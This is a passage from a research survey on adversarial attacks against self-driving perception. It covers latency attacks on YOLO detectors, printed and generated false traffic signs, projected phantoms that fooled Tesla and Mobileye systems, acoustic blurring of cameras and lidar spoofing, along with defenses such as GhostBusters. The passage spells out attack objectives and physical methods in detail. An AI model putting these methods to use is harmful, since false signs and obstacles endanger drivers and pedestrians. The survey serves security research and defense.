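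*Latency NMS Attacks* re-tested Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, *Overload* and a successor to Phantom Sponges, and found only very limited delays under realistic conditions. According to the survey's account, the perturbations failed on other YOLO versions and even on other sizes of the same version. The universal perturbations also failed on pictures from a different collection, including a different set of driving scenes. When NMS ran on a graphics processor, the attacks could not produce enough boxes to delay a detector beyond limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, the delay could reach two seconds for YOLOv5, but YOLOv8 passes at most 8,000 boxes to NMS, which kept its delay under half a second.

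*Can't Slow me Down* (2024) reports the opposite for versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 converted for faster hardware. The *Overload* attack still lengthened their running time by a factor of 1.1 to 13.5. The two findings are compatible because a factor of 13 turns 15 milliseconds into about 200, which is far over a limit of 33 milliseconds but within a limit of 500. The conversion in *Can't Slow me Down* also covered only the network, not NMS. The wide range of factors suggests that the result depends at least as much on the set-up as on the attack.

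The software for recent YOLO models reports at most 300 objects per picture by default, whereas the original experiments allowed 30,000. With the default limit in place, the detectors in the re-test still reported between 152 and 300 objects under the four attacks, compared with 6 without an attack. An attack that fails to slow a detector can therefore still fill its output with false objects, provided the attacker has the exact model.

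### Detectors without NMS

Some newer detectors work without NMS. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), YOLOv10 has two sets of outputs during training. One learns from several boxes per object, which gives the network more to learn from, and the other learns to give each object exactly one box. After training, the detector uses only the second set, which produces hardly any duplicates and so needs no filter to remove them. YOLO26 follows the same principle, and *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of the model, concludes that its running time does not depend on how many objects the picture contains. RT-DETR, from another family of detectors, has a fixed set of 300 outputs and learns to use one for each object.

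Shrinking the boxes, as Daedalus does, does not help an attack on such detectors, because no later step compares the boxes. Phantom Sponges cannot delay these detectors either. But the network computes each box's score from the pixels, so an attacker can still raise the scores of boxes that contain no object, as TOG does.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, tested this on all three models. They turned the number of reported objects into something with a gradient by giving each box a weight

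$$w_i=\sigma\big(50\,(c_i-0.25)\big),$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of the box, 0.25 is the detection threshold and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. A box at 0.24 counts as 0.38 of an object and a box at 0.26 as 0.62. For the two YOLO models, the attack raises the sum of these weights and also rewards boxes that lie far apart. RT-DETR resisted this objective, so for that model the program pushed each output separately over the threshold. With TOG's limit of 8/255 and a perturbation made for one particular frame, YOLO26 reported 40 objects instead of 7.

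The detector took no longer to process the altered frames, but the tracker, which runs after it, did. A tracker links the detections in successive frames so that a car keeps one identity as it moves. It compares each new detection with every object it is following, and it keeps a false object on its list for some time after the detector stops reporting it. The table shows the effect of a universal perturbation at 8/255 on 593 driving frames, with a separate perturbation for each detector.

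| Detector | Objects reported per frame | Tracker time | Detector and tracker together |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 6.0 → 9.1 | × 1.25 | × 1.11 |
| YOLOv10 | 5.9 → 14.2 | × 1.59 | × 1.24 |
| RT-DETR | 22.8 → 65.4 | × 2.22 | × 1.22 |

These delays are modest. In a related test at the same limit, the tracker used for the table met the deadline of 33 milliseconds per frame every time. Serious delays appeared only with changes of up to 32/255, four times that limit. In the worst case, YOLOv10 with a slower tracker, processing took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

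The table doesn't show how many of the added detections are false, because Gu and colleagues counted reported objects without comparing them with the true ones. A rise from 7 to 40 in one frame almost certainly comes from false objects, but a rise from 6.0 to 9.1 might include some distant cars that had been just below the threshold. In a small check on six frames, YOLOv10 reported an average of 7.5 objects without noise, 7.3 and 7.7 with two kinds of random noise, and 10.5 with the computed perturbation. This supports the attack's effect but doesn't establish whether the added objects were false.

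The attacker in these tests knows the detector's weights and can alter the data between camera and detector, for instance through a compromised camera driver. Gu and colleagues did not try stickers or projected light.

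## False signs at driving distance and on production cars

The Creation Attack worked indoors, within about 3 metres of the camera. A car has to recognise a sign from much further away, while moving and in whatever light there is. Several groups have since tested false signs under such conditions, but their success rates don't all measure the same thing. Most groups report the share of video frames in which a detector reports the false sign. Some count each drive past the sign as one success or failure. A few describe what the car's dashboard displayed, or whether the car stopped. A sign that a detector reports in 30% of frames might appear on the dashboard in every drive or in none, depending on the software between the detector and the dashboard.

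### A small pattern inside a large one

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, printed posters 60 centimetres square that YOLO v3 reported as stop signs from up to 25 metres away. They also used stickers to hide real stop signs from the detector, so the two attacks can be compared.

From 25 metres, such a poster takes up only a few pixels, while from close up it fills much of the picture. Zhao and colleagues used two patterns, one for near and one for far, and nested the near pattern inside the far one. Expectation over transformation instead averages one pattern over all sizes.

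The nesting relies on the three grids of YOLO v3, where the coarsest detects large objects and the finest detects small ones. The detector reports an object if any one grid detects it. Zhao and colleagues targeted the finest grid at every distance, because it detects objects from the fewest pixels and so should be the easiest to mislead. From far away, the whole poster is small enough for that grid. From close up, the poster is too large but its centre is about the right size, so the centre carries the pattern for the near view.

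At each step, the program pastes the poster $X$ into a picture and checks its size $S$ there against a limit $S_0$:

$$X\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\begin{cases}X-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_X L) & \text{if } S\le S_0,\\[2pt] X-\epsilon\,M\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_X L) & \text{if } S>S_0.\end{cases}$$

The mask $M$ restricts the change to the centre, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and clipping keeps the colours within the range of an image file. The published formula has plus signs, although the loss $L$ has to decrease. An update for a far view changes the whole poster, including the centre, so the colours there have to work at both distances.

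The loss looks only at the box $k$ where the poster is:

$$L = 1-C_k+\beta\sum_j\,(p_{k,j}-y_j)^2.$$

$C_k$ is the objectness of that box, $p_{k,j}$ is its probability for class $j$, and $\beta$ is a weight. The target $y_j$ is 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for every other class. This loss optimizes objectness and class probability together, which almost always failed in Zhang and colleagues' test on YOLOv5. It worked for Zhao's posters, perhaps because a poster's pixels can change by any amount, while Zhang's perturbations had to stay small.

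Zhao and colleagues measured how much each of their additions to the hiding attack contributed, but they did not do the same for the nesting, so it is unknown how much of the longer range is due to nesting.

### Success by distance, angle and weather

On a cloudy day, YOLO v3 reported a stop sign in over 98% of frames from 5 to 10 metres away, even at 60 degrees to the side. From 10 to 15 metres, the rate stayed above 70% at angles up to 45 degrees. Straight ahead, it was above 80% out to 25 metres. On a sunny day, the poster worked well between 5 and 15 metres, but the rate dropped quickly beyond that. Zhao and colleagues attributed the drop to reflected light.

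The stickers on real signs showed the opposite trend and worked best from far away and from the side. The detector needs detail to report a stop sign, whether real or false, and it gets less detail from a distance or at an angle.

The researchers then filmed both attacks with a phone inside a moving car, starting 25 metres away, and ran the detector on the recordings. At the crossroad, the car turned left past the sign.

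| Attack and speed | Straight road | Crossroad |
|---|---|---|
| False stop sign, 6 km/h | 63% | 81% |
| False stop sign, 30 km/h | 76% | 78% |
| Hidden stop sign, 6 km/h | 75% | 64% |
| Hidden stop sign, 30 km/h | 72% | 60% |

These percentages are shares of frames. At 30 km/h a car covers 25 metres in 3 seconds, or about 90 frames of ordinary video, so 76% is roughly 68 frames with a false stop sign. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many drives each figure covers. No car reacted to the false signs, because the detector processed the video only after the drives.

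The spacing of the detections also matters, as it did for the Creation Attack. For recordings made at about walking pace, Zhao and colleagues also reported the highest detection rate over any 100 consecutive frames filmed from more than 10 metres away. Outdoors, YOLO v3 detected the false sign in at least 93% of those frames. But the camera moved only a few metres in 100 frames, whereas a car at 30 km/h travels about 28 metres in the same 3.3 seconds. Detections can therefore be nearly continuous over a short stretch of road, but a driving system would need them to continue over a whole approach.

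### The same poster on other detectors

Zhao and colleagues tested their videos of the false sign on four detectors they had not used to compute it. Seven years later, Ma, Wang and colleagues pasted the pattern from Zhao's group, at random sizes and angles, into 1,000 photographs without stop signs (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, 2025). The table gives the share of video frames or photographs in which each detector reported a stop sign.

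| Detector | Indoor video | Outdoor video | Pasted into photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 51.8% | 48.2% | 20.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | 2% | 56.2% | 6.7% |
| R-FCN | 20% | 47.4% | not tested |
| SSD | 0% | 8.4% | 1.8% |
| YOLO v5 | not tested | not tested | 0.5% |

The pattern still scored 98.6% in the later test on YOLO v3, the detector it was made for, so it still worked but depended heavily on that one model. The columns don't measure the same quantity because the tests differ in too many ways (printed or pasted, moving or still, perhaps different versions of the detectors). Even so, the outdoor figures of around 50% look like the favourable end of the range.

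The attack's success rate against Mask R-CNN rose from 2% indoors to 56.2% outdoors. Zhao and colleagues suggested that this detector reports stop signs very readily, which would make false ones easy to create and real ones hard to hide. That doesn't explain the low indoor rate, but the surroundings might. They also found that real signs were much easier to hide indoors than outdoors, and easier without a pole than with one, so detectors seem to take the surroundings into account. A street scene may therefore make detectors more likely to report a stop sign, whether it is real or false.

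### Hidden signs on four production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was an early attempt to move from attacking detectors that researchers download to attacking the system in a production car. It extends the method of Sitawarin and colleagues and describes altered signs that consistently misled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. The new patterns were tailored to speed limit signs so that people would notice them less. The result comes from a single system and bears more on mislabelling signs than on detecting signs that are not there.

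Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the recognition of stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs in four production cars. To keep the models anonymous, they listed five, one of which they had not tested. They estimated that these cars' systems made up at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They took the attacks from three earlier academic works, including Zhao's, and computed the patterns for YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN because they had no access to the software in the cars.

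The tests on production cars used only hiding attacks. Of 30 combinations, 28 failed. An attack could succeed 100% of the time against one particular function, but this did not carry over to other cars and signs. The overall success rate was far below what the same kinds of attack had achieved on academic detectors.

Wang, Xie and colleagues calculated the system-level success of false signs from results on academic detectors, and did not drive a car past one. Their study is therefore direct evidence that hiding attacks transfer poorly to real cars, but not that false signs do. The two attacks should be considered separately because of something the researchers found in the cars.

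### How a memory for signs changes the odds

Commercial systems commonly keep a recognised sign in memory until the car no longer needs it, for instance when the car passes the sign's location. Wang, Xie and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. It makes sense for ordinary driving, because a lorry may block the view of a stop sign for a second and the car should still stop.

The memory keeps false signs as well as real ones, and a single recognition is enough to store a sign. A false sign therefore needs to be recognized only once, whereas a hiding attack has to work until the car has passed the real sign. Majority voting over recent frames, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2017, reduces this difference because it drops a false sign soon after the detections stop.

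A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose an approach offers $n$ independent chances, the attack works on each with probability $p$, and one recognition is enough for the memory. Then

$$P_{\text{false sign}}=1-(1-p)^n,\qquad P_{\text{hidden sign}}=p^n.$$

With five chances, the success rates per approach are as follows.

| Success on each chance | False sign | Hidden sign |
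|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |

When $p$ is 50%, the gap between the two attacks is about 94 percentage points. Wang, Xie and colleagues report that the gap can be 93.8 points or more, and that the usual frame-level rate can differ from the system-level rate by around 50 points. They conclude that hiding a sign is at least as hard as creating a false one. The model gives the same result, since $p^n\le p\le 1-(1-p)^n$ for any number of chances $n$.

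In Zhao's drives at 30 km/h on the straight road, the false sign succeeded in 76% of frames and the hidden sign in 72%. These rates are similar, but a car with this kind of memory would very probably have stored the real sign, because the detector still detected it in more than a quarter of the frames.

A pattern that works in one frame will usually work in the next, because two pictures taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical. In the extreme case, where a pattern works for an entire approach or not at all, memory makes no difference and both attacks succeed with probability $p$. Real approaches fall between this extreme and fully independent frames.

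The outcome also depends on how many recognitions the car requires before it stores a sign. Suppose it requires three in a row. If each attack has five chances and a 50% success rate at each, a false sign is stored only 25% of the time, while a hiding attack keeps a real sign from being stored 75% of the time, so hiding now has the advantage. With twenty chances, the false sign is ahead again, at 79% to 21%. A designer can thus make false signs harder to plant by requiring more confirmation, but the car will then recognise real signs later or miss some that are visible only briefly.

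Memory may explain some of the 28 failures, but so could poor transfer, because a pattern that has no effect on the car's detector fails with or without memory. A test with a false sign separates the two explanations better. Memory helps this kind of attack, so a failure would suggest poor transfer. Some of the same researchers soon ran such a test.

### Posters that two cars displayed as signs

The new test used pictures that a generative model had drawn from scratch, as Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) had already done with logos in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*. They adjusted the random numbers that a logo generator turns into pictures, rather than the pixels, until a detector reported a traffic sign. They printed six logos made for two versions of Faster R-CNN. When each logo was tested on the version it was made for, the detector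 reported the false sign in 34 of 36 photographs. It reported none for two ordinary logos photographed from the same six positions as a control.

Ma and colleagues used a text-to-image model, which turns random noise into a picture that matches a written description. Their method, DiffSign, adjusts the noise and one of the model's text inputs to reduce

$$L=L_s+\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(0,\,T-c_i)^2.$$

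Here $c_i$ is the score for the target sign in one of the $k$ boxes that best overlap the picture, $T$ is the detection threshold, and $\lambda$ is a weight. A box whose score is above the threshold adds nothing to the loss. The other term, $L_s$, keeps the picture close to a description that leaves out the features people recognise, so a stop sign may have a ghost where the word should be.

Such a poster can still resemble a real sign. Among 121 participants, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Zhao's pattern also got 21%, but only 12% of participants thought it likely to appear in daily life, compared with 41% for DiffSign. Resemblance alone does not produce the detections. When Ma and colleagues removed the detection term from the loss, the success rate on pasted stop-sign pictures fell to 0.9%.

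Outdoors, at distances up to 30 metres, YOLO v5 reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The rate for stop-sign posters was 85.4% in sunshine and 47.8% at night, while the rate for 5 km/h speed-limit posters stayed above 96% in all conditions. The stop-sign posters also worked on detectors they were not made for. With the poster straight ahead on a sunny day, the rate averaged 100% on Faster R-CNN and 64% on YOLO v4, though on YOLO v4 it fell to 17% beyond 25 metres.

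The researchers tested two production cars from leading brands. One doesn't recognise stop signs, so they used a 5 km/h limit and a "children crossing" warning instead. They put the posters in front of the car or off to the side and drove past ten times in each arrangement, while a passenger in the back watched the displays. Between runs, they moved the car away to clear its memory. The false sign appeared in 97% of passes, which at ten runs per arrangement probably means one failure in 30 or 40 runs.

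This rate counts approaches on which the car displayed a false sign, so it can't be compared with the 83.3%, which counts frames. The car's memory should raise the rate, because one successful stretch is enough. The result doesn't contradict the 28 failures, since both the attack and the method of making the pattern had changed. It shows that a false sign can get through commercial software even when the attacker has no access to its internals. We don't know how many other cars would display one, and Ma and colleagues list the small number of systems as a limitation. They also don't report driving past similar posters that hadn't been optimised.

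In ten driving-simulator runs with varied starting positions, the simulated car stopped every time for the DiffSign stop sign and never for Zhao's pattern. The difference was mainly due to range. In a separate outdoor comparison on YOLO v3, DiffSign worked out to 30 metres, while Zhao's pattern worked only up to about 15, much as it had in Zhao's own test on a sunny day.

At 60 km/h a car covers 15 metres in 0.9 seconds, and Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of 20 metres at that speed on a dry road. A car that first recognised a false stop sign at 15 metres could therefore show it on the dashboard and keep it in memory until passing it, without stopping. The car might still brake sharply, but the simulation did not count that.

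## Projected pictures and disturbed cameras

An attacker can also try to make a car stop by showing it an ordinary picture of a stop sign. This requires no computed pattern or knowledge of the car's software, and if the picture is projected or shown on a screen, the attacker can remove it before anyone investigates. In 2020 researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested such pictures on driver-assistance systems already on sale. A year later another group disturbed the camera with sound instead of changing the scene, and detectors reported nonexistent objects in the blurred images.

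### Pictures shown for less than half a second

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, use "phantom" to mean a picture without depth that a driver-assistance system (ADAS) treats as a real object. They tested Tesla's Autopilot in a Model X (hardware versions HW 2.5 and HW 3) and the Mobileye 630. Autopilot can steer and brake, while the Mobileye 630 only informs and warns the driver.

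The researchers projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road in front of the Tesla, which was travelling at 18 mph. The car displayed a pedestrian on its dashboard and braked to 14 mph. The first version of *Phantom of the ADAS*, from January 2020, also reports steering into the lane of oncoming traffic.

The researchers showed stop signs to the Tesla on a screen two metres away, for between one video frame and one second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. The Mobileye device needed only an eighth of a second, according to Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a reprint of a Wired article. In an earlier test, described in Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, a drone projected a speed limit sign onto a building, and the Mobileye device alerted the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h. Displaying the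 sign for 100 milliseconds was enough to fool the device. It ignored signs of the wrong shape but accepted signs of the wrong colour or size.

Nassi and colleagues also hid a stop sign in an advertisement on a television screen beside the Tesla's path, to simulate a hacked billboard. The HW 3 car stopped in the middle of the road. They give the sign's duration as 125 milliseconds on their project page but as 500 milliseconds in a later article. The longer figure fits the screen test better, and they may have put the 125 milliseconds reported for the Mobileye device on the project page by mistake. The road tests were demonstrations and don't show how often a car would react.

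### The makers' replies

Mobileye saw nothing wrong with its system's response. According to *Phantom Menace*, the company told the researchers that the system "saw an image of a street sign, and this is good enough". Its executives told Ars Technica that they would use the word "spoofing" only for inputs that people could not be expected to recognise as an attack. They thought the same image recognition would also be adequate for semi-autonomous cars, which could check it against other inputs such as GPS.

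Tesla first replied that it could not comment on a car whose internal configuration the researchers had changed. They had switched on an experimental feature for recognising stop signs. The objection is fair for the early stop-sign results, which don't show what a customer's car would have done at the time, but it doesn't explain why the car braked for a projected pedestrian. In October 2020 Tesla wrote to the researchers that Autopilot was meant only for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel. The researchers answered that many people don't use it that way.

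The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but these could not have detected a pedestrian where there was only light on the road. Nassi and colleagues think the car probably follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and acts on the camera's detection even when the other sensors detect nothing. Tesla has not confirmed this.

### A committee of four networks

The researchers' countermeasure, GhostBusters, leaves the object detector as it is and checks each traffic sign after the detector has reported it. Four small networks look at different evidence:

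- The context network receives the surroundings with the sign cut out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for the texture of bricks or leaves showing through the sign.
- The light network checks the brightness, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects.
- The depth network compares successive frames to see how different parts of the scene move.

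A fifth network combines their findings and decides whether the sign is real. An early version with three networks caught 97.6% of phantoms but rejected 2% of real objects. Nassi and colleagues report that, with the depth network added, the system caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%, also without rejecting any. Across seven sign detectors, the system cut the average success rate of the attacks from about 90% to below 1%.

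The test set had 5,108 pictures. If half of them showed real signs, the system could accept every one and still have a true error rate of about one rejected real sign in 850, and a car passes many signs in a week. The test pictures were also a fifth of the collection used to train the networks, with phantoms projected onto nine surfaces at night, so the result may not carry over to other surfaces and projectors. The system was trained to check signs, so the 99.4% does not measure how well it would tell projected pedestrians from real ones, and rejecting a real pedestrian would be far more serious than rejecting a real sign.

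The researchers considered an attacker who knows about the committee. In tests with eight white-box attacks, the full committee's accuracy was on average more than 50% higher than its individual members' accuracy. An attacker can choose the pixels of a projection but has much less control over how it moves relative to the wall behind it.

### Drawings that seem to stand on the road

Paint on the road can also make a flat picture look like an object. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, used the technique of pavement artists, who stretch a drawing so that it looks upright from one position. They placed such drawings of cars on the road in a driving simulator. For a camera at height $H$ and a distance $d$ from the near edge, a drawing that should look like an object of height $h$ has to extend

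$$L=\frac{d\,h}{H-h}$$

along the road. The length grows without limit as $h$ approaches $H$, so a drawing cannot show an object as tall as the camera is high.

The same geometry makes it possible to detect the illusion with a moving camera, because the drawing's subject, unlike a real object, appears to grow taller as the camera approaches. From another distance $d'$, the subject appears to be $HL/(d'+L)$ tall. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the drawing is 16 metres long, the subject appears 0.75 metres tall from 16 metres away, 1 metre from 8 metres and 1.2 metres from 4 metres.

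In Shuvo and Hossain's simulation, the road is empty and the detector reports a car on it, which is a false detection. They call the results false-positive vehicle detections when comparing them with ShapeShifter, and they found that YOLO v5 computed almost the same internal features for the drawing as for the original photograph of the car. But the paper's wording leaves some doubt about what kind of error they measured. They count a frame as a success when the drawing causes a "misclassification", which suggests a wrong label on a real object. Their printed objective also suggests this, because it maximises the difference between the detector's outputs for the drawing and the photograph. Taken literally, it would favour drawings that the detector no longer recognises as cars.

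At speeds from 20 to 50 mph, the drawings began to work when the car was within 10 metres and reached a success rate of 100% before it came within 7 metres. The summary's figure of over 90% applies to the best conditions. Averaged over distances from 3 to 9 metres, the rate was 71% for Faster R-CNN, 54% for SSD, 52% for YOLO v5 and 27% for RetinaNet. The Faster R-CNN average was measured in good weather, and rain lowered it to 56%.

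Shuvo and Hossain had adjusted the drawings only for YOLO v2, not for any of these four detectors. Zhao's poster transferred poorly because it relied on the peculiarities of YOLO v3. A picture of a car should transfer much better because it has the features that any car detector has to recognise.

At 30 to 40 mph, a car that first detects the drawing from 8 metres away reaches it in 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. Shuvo and Hossain argue that this forces hard braking, but a system that waits half a second for confirmation might drive over the drawing before it reacts. Their second simulation, which models the radio messages between cars, assumes that the car brakes. Nobody has reported a test of these drawings on a real road.

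### Sound that blurs the picture

Many cameras have an image stabiliser, which measures the camera's movement with motion sensors and shifts the lens or the picture to cancel it. Sound at a suitable pitch can make such a sensor vibrate and report movement while the camera is still. The stabiliser then corrects for this false movement and blurs the picture. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) chose the blur to make a detector miss an object, report one that was not there, or mislabel one.

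In their model, each pixel of the blurred picture $B$ is an average of pixels from the sharp picture $X$, taken along the path of the false movement:

$$B(i,j)=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}X(i+u_k,\;j+v_k),$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the displacements at moment $k$ of the exposure. Blur can therefore only mix colours that are already in the scene. It can smear a bright patch and a dark one into something with the outline of a person, but it cannot paint a pattern as a sticker does. The attacks that created or altered objects did slightly worse at night, when most pixels are dark.

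The attacker controls only four numbers, the false acceleration in three directions and one false rotation. Ji and colleagues treated the detector as a black box and searched for values of these four numbers that gave the wanted result. To create an object, they minimised

$$-\,w_1\,\frac{S_{\text{box}}\,S_{\text{class}}}{\sum_i \text{IoU}_i}+w_2\,\|\Delta\|_p.$$

The numerator is the new box's confidence for the chosen class, $\Delta$ is the change to the picture, and the two $w$ are weights. The denominator adds up the new box's overlap with every object already reported, so that the search favours a new object over a distorted old one. (As printed, the formula divides by zero for a box that overlaps nothing, which is the ideal case, so a working program needs some correction there.)

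Most of the results come from simulated blur on 400 driving pictures. The physical test used a phone mounted in a moving car, with the loudspeaker about 10 centimetres away, and Faster R-CNN processed the recordings afterwards.

| Attack | Simulated blur | Phone in a moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding an object | 100% | 98.3% |
| Creating an object | 87.9% | 43.7% |
| Altering an object | 95.1% | 43.1% |

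The two columns measure different tasks for creation, so the drop from 87.9% in simulation to 43.7% in the car is not a like-for-like comparison. The simulated figure counts a new object of any of six classes that matter for driving, such as a car or a traffic light. In the car, the researchers named one class in advance. When they did the same in simulation, the rates on Faster R-CNN were 37.9% and 40.9% on two sets of pictures, about the same as the physical rate. The class also makes a large difference. Across the detectors, simulated blur produced a false car in 57.5% to 90.5% of attempts but a false stop sign in only 0.5% to 16.5%.

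The figure for the physical test comes from four five-second videos. The rate was 75.7% for a bus at a crossroads, 43.9% for a truck in a tunnel, 37.9% for a person on a campus road and 17.1% for a truck in a city lane. Ji and colleagues don't report how often the detector found such objects on the same drives without the sound. They also didn't test a car's own camera, and they say it is unclear which products are at risk. The journal version, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors*, adds two lane detectors.

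A later experiment involved neither the stabiliser nor a search for a particular blur. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) fixed a webcam to a loudspeaker, pointed it at pictures on a monitor and played low, audible tones. The most disruptive pitches lowered YOLO11's detection rate by nearly 10%. This rate is the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, whether or not the detected objects are real, and the paper does not report how many detections were false.

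Their examples do include a false detection, a stretch of road reported as a person, but it is labelled "misclassification". The picture for "spurious detection" shows a traffic light reported as a person, which is a mislabelling. Vibration can thus produce false objects by accident. The loudspeaker in this experiment shook the camera directly, so the result does not establish that a distant one could do the same.

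### Right about the picture, wrong about the road

In ordinary training pictures, a region that looks like a pedestrian nearly always shows one who was standing there, so a detector does not learn to distinguish a real pedestrian from a picture of one. This is why Faster R-CNN reports the people in advertising photographs as pedestrians.

A person would answer no to both questions about a Creation Attack sticker, so the detector is wrong on either reading. A person would answer yes to the first question and no to the second about a projected pedestrian, so the detector is correct if its output means only "this looks like a pedestrian". On that reading, Mobileye's reply is a reasonable defence of a sign detector. It is a weak defence of a driver-assistance system, because the system tells the driver the speed limit and no driver would take the limit from a sign that a drone projects onto a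 building.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, similarly describe the model in their own projection test as working correctly but on a false scene. They projected lane lines in front of a small robot car whose network computes a steering target directly from the picture. The system contains no object detector, so there were no false detections to count. The steering deviated from normal by 0.274 on average, compared with 0.018 without an attack. A computed perturbation of the kind Goodfellow and colleagues introduced had practically the same effect (0.272), although a person would have recognised only the projected lines as lines and could not have made sense of the perturbation.

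Projecting an attack does not make it a depiction. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes infrared laser patterns that cameras pick up but people cannot see, so these belong with the stickers. Poltergeist also belongs there in this respect, because its blurred pictures mean nothing to a person. Other cases fall between stickers and depictions. The Mobileye device accepted signs in colours that no real sign has, and some people thought that DiffSign's pictures contained real signs.

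The distinction affects which remedies can work. A person can tell from the picture alone that a sticker is not a stop sign, so a better detector could in principle do the same. But if a projection gave the camera exactly the same pixels as a real pedestrian, any detector working from that one picture would have to treat the two alike, and training it to report nothing would make it miss real people. Actual projections are less perfect, which is why GhostBusters can use their brightness and texture to detect them. As projections improve, detectors will need evidence from outside that single picture.

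Depth gives the most direct evidence of whether a sign is real. When a car moves forward by 1 metre, a point 20 metres ahead and slightly to the side shifts outwards in the picture by 1/19, or 5.3%, of its distance from the centre. A point 40 metres ahead shifts by 1/39, or 2.6%. A real sign 20 metres away therefore moves about twice as fast in the picture as a wall 20 metres behind it, while a sign projected onto the wall moves with the wall. Depth is less useful for a sign shown on a billboard, because the billboard may stand where a real sign could. Context is then needed as well, since a real stop sign is unlikely to appear in the corner of an advertisement.

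Checking how long an object stays in view helps mostly against very short displays. A system could require a sign to stay in view for one second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. That delay is acceptable for a sign visible from far away but not for a child who runs into the road. An attacker could also show the picture for longer, though people would then be more likely to notice it.

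Checks of this kind have a cost even when they are accurate. If $p$ is the probability that a pedestrian is real, braking is the better choice whenever

$$p\,C_{\text{hit}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{brake}},$$

where $C_{\text{hit}}$ is the cost of not braking for a real person and $C_{\text{brake}}$ that of braking for nothing. If the first is 1,000 times the second, the car should brake whenever $p$ exceeds about 0.1%. A check that is 99% sure of a projection would not be enough to justify driving on. Nassi made the same point to Wired without the arithmetic: a system that ignores everything its other sensors fail to confirm will probably have some accidents.

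Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect at the self-driving company Cruise, replied in Cyber@BGU's reprint that cars with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, had already solved this problem. The Ben-Gurion group had not tested such cars. Miller's argument is strong for the projected pedestrian, since a scanner would find only flat road there. It is weaker for signs, because they are flat anyway and the car needs its camera to read their colours and letters. The argument also holds only if the scanner's measurements are genuine, and *Cross-Modal Phantom* concerns attackers who deceive the camera and the scanner together.

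## False obstacles in laser-scanner data

A lidar, the laser scanner in Miller's reply, does not register a projected picture as an object. But it detects objects by the laser light that returns to it, so an attacker can create false obstacles by sending it light or redirecting its own.

### From light pulses to a box

The scanner fires short pulses of infrared light and times their reflections. If a pulse returns after a time $\Delta t$, it has travelled to an object and back at the speed of light $c$, so the object is at a distance of

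$$d=\frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}.$$

A laser pulse reflected from 5 metres away returns after about 33 nanoseconds, and each further metre adds 6.7 nanoseconds. The scanner calculates distance from this delay and combines it with the angle of the pulse to locate one point in space. The VLP-16, an older scanner used in most of the early attack research, has 16 lasers at different vertical angles and spins to cover the full circle. All the points from one turn form a point cloud.

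The point cloud thins with distance because the pulses spread apart. The number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance, so a car with 2,000 points at 7 metres has only about 60 at 40 metres. A nearby car can also have few points if another car hides most of it. A useful detector has to recognise both distant and partly hidden cars.

Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, converts the laser scanner's point cloud into a grid of 512 by 512 cells seen from above. It records eight values for each cell, such as the number of points and their greatest height. A neural network uses these values to compute an objectness and a confidence for every cell. Apollo groups cells with an objectness above 0.5 into clusters, drops the clusters with low average confidence, and draws a three-dimensional box around each of the rest. Other detectors sort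 the points into vertical columns, as PointPillars does, or work on the points directly, as PointRCNN does.

A basic scanner accepts any strong enough pulse of the right wavelength as a reflection of the pulse it sent. If an attacker's pulse arrives 33 nanoseconds after the scanner fires, the scanner records a point 5 metres away, whether or not anything is there. To choose that distance, the attacker has to predict when the scanner will fire. This is easy with older scanners because they fire in a fixed sequence.

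### Sixty false points

By 2017, researchers had placed about ten false points in a scanner's data, but nobody had shown that a driving system would report them as an obstacle. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, raised the number to about 100, of which 60 were reliable. These points covered only 8 degrees of the scanner's horizontal view. The researchers first tried them without optimisation, at 100 different angles and then in 100 random patterns, and the driving system Apollo reported no false obstacles.

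They then optimised the placement of the points. An attacker with a laser has much less freedom than one who edits pixels, so the program adjusted only three numbers: the rotation $\theta$ of the whole group of points around the scanner, its shift in distance $\tau$, and its height scale $s$. It minimised

$$\min_{\theta,\tau,s}\;\sum_{\text{cells}}(1-O\cdot P)\,M,$$

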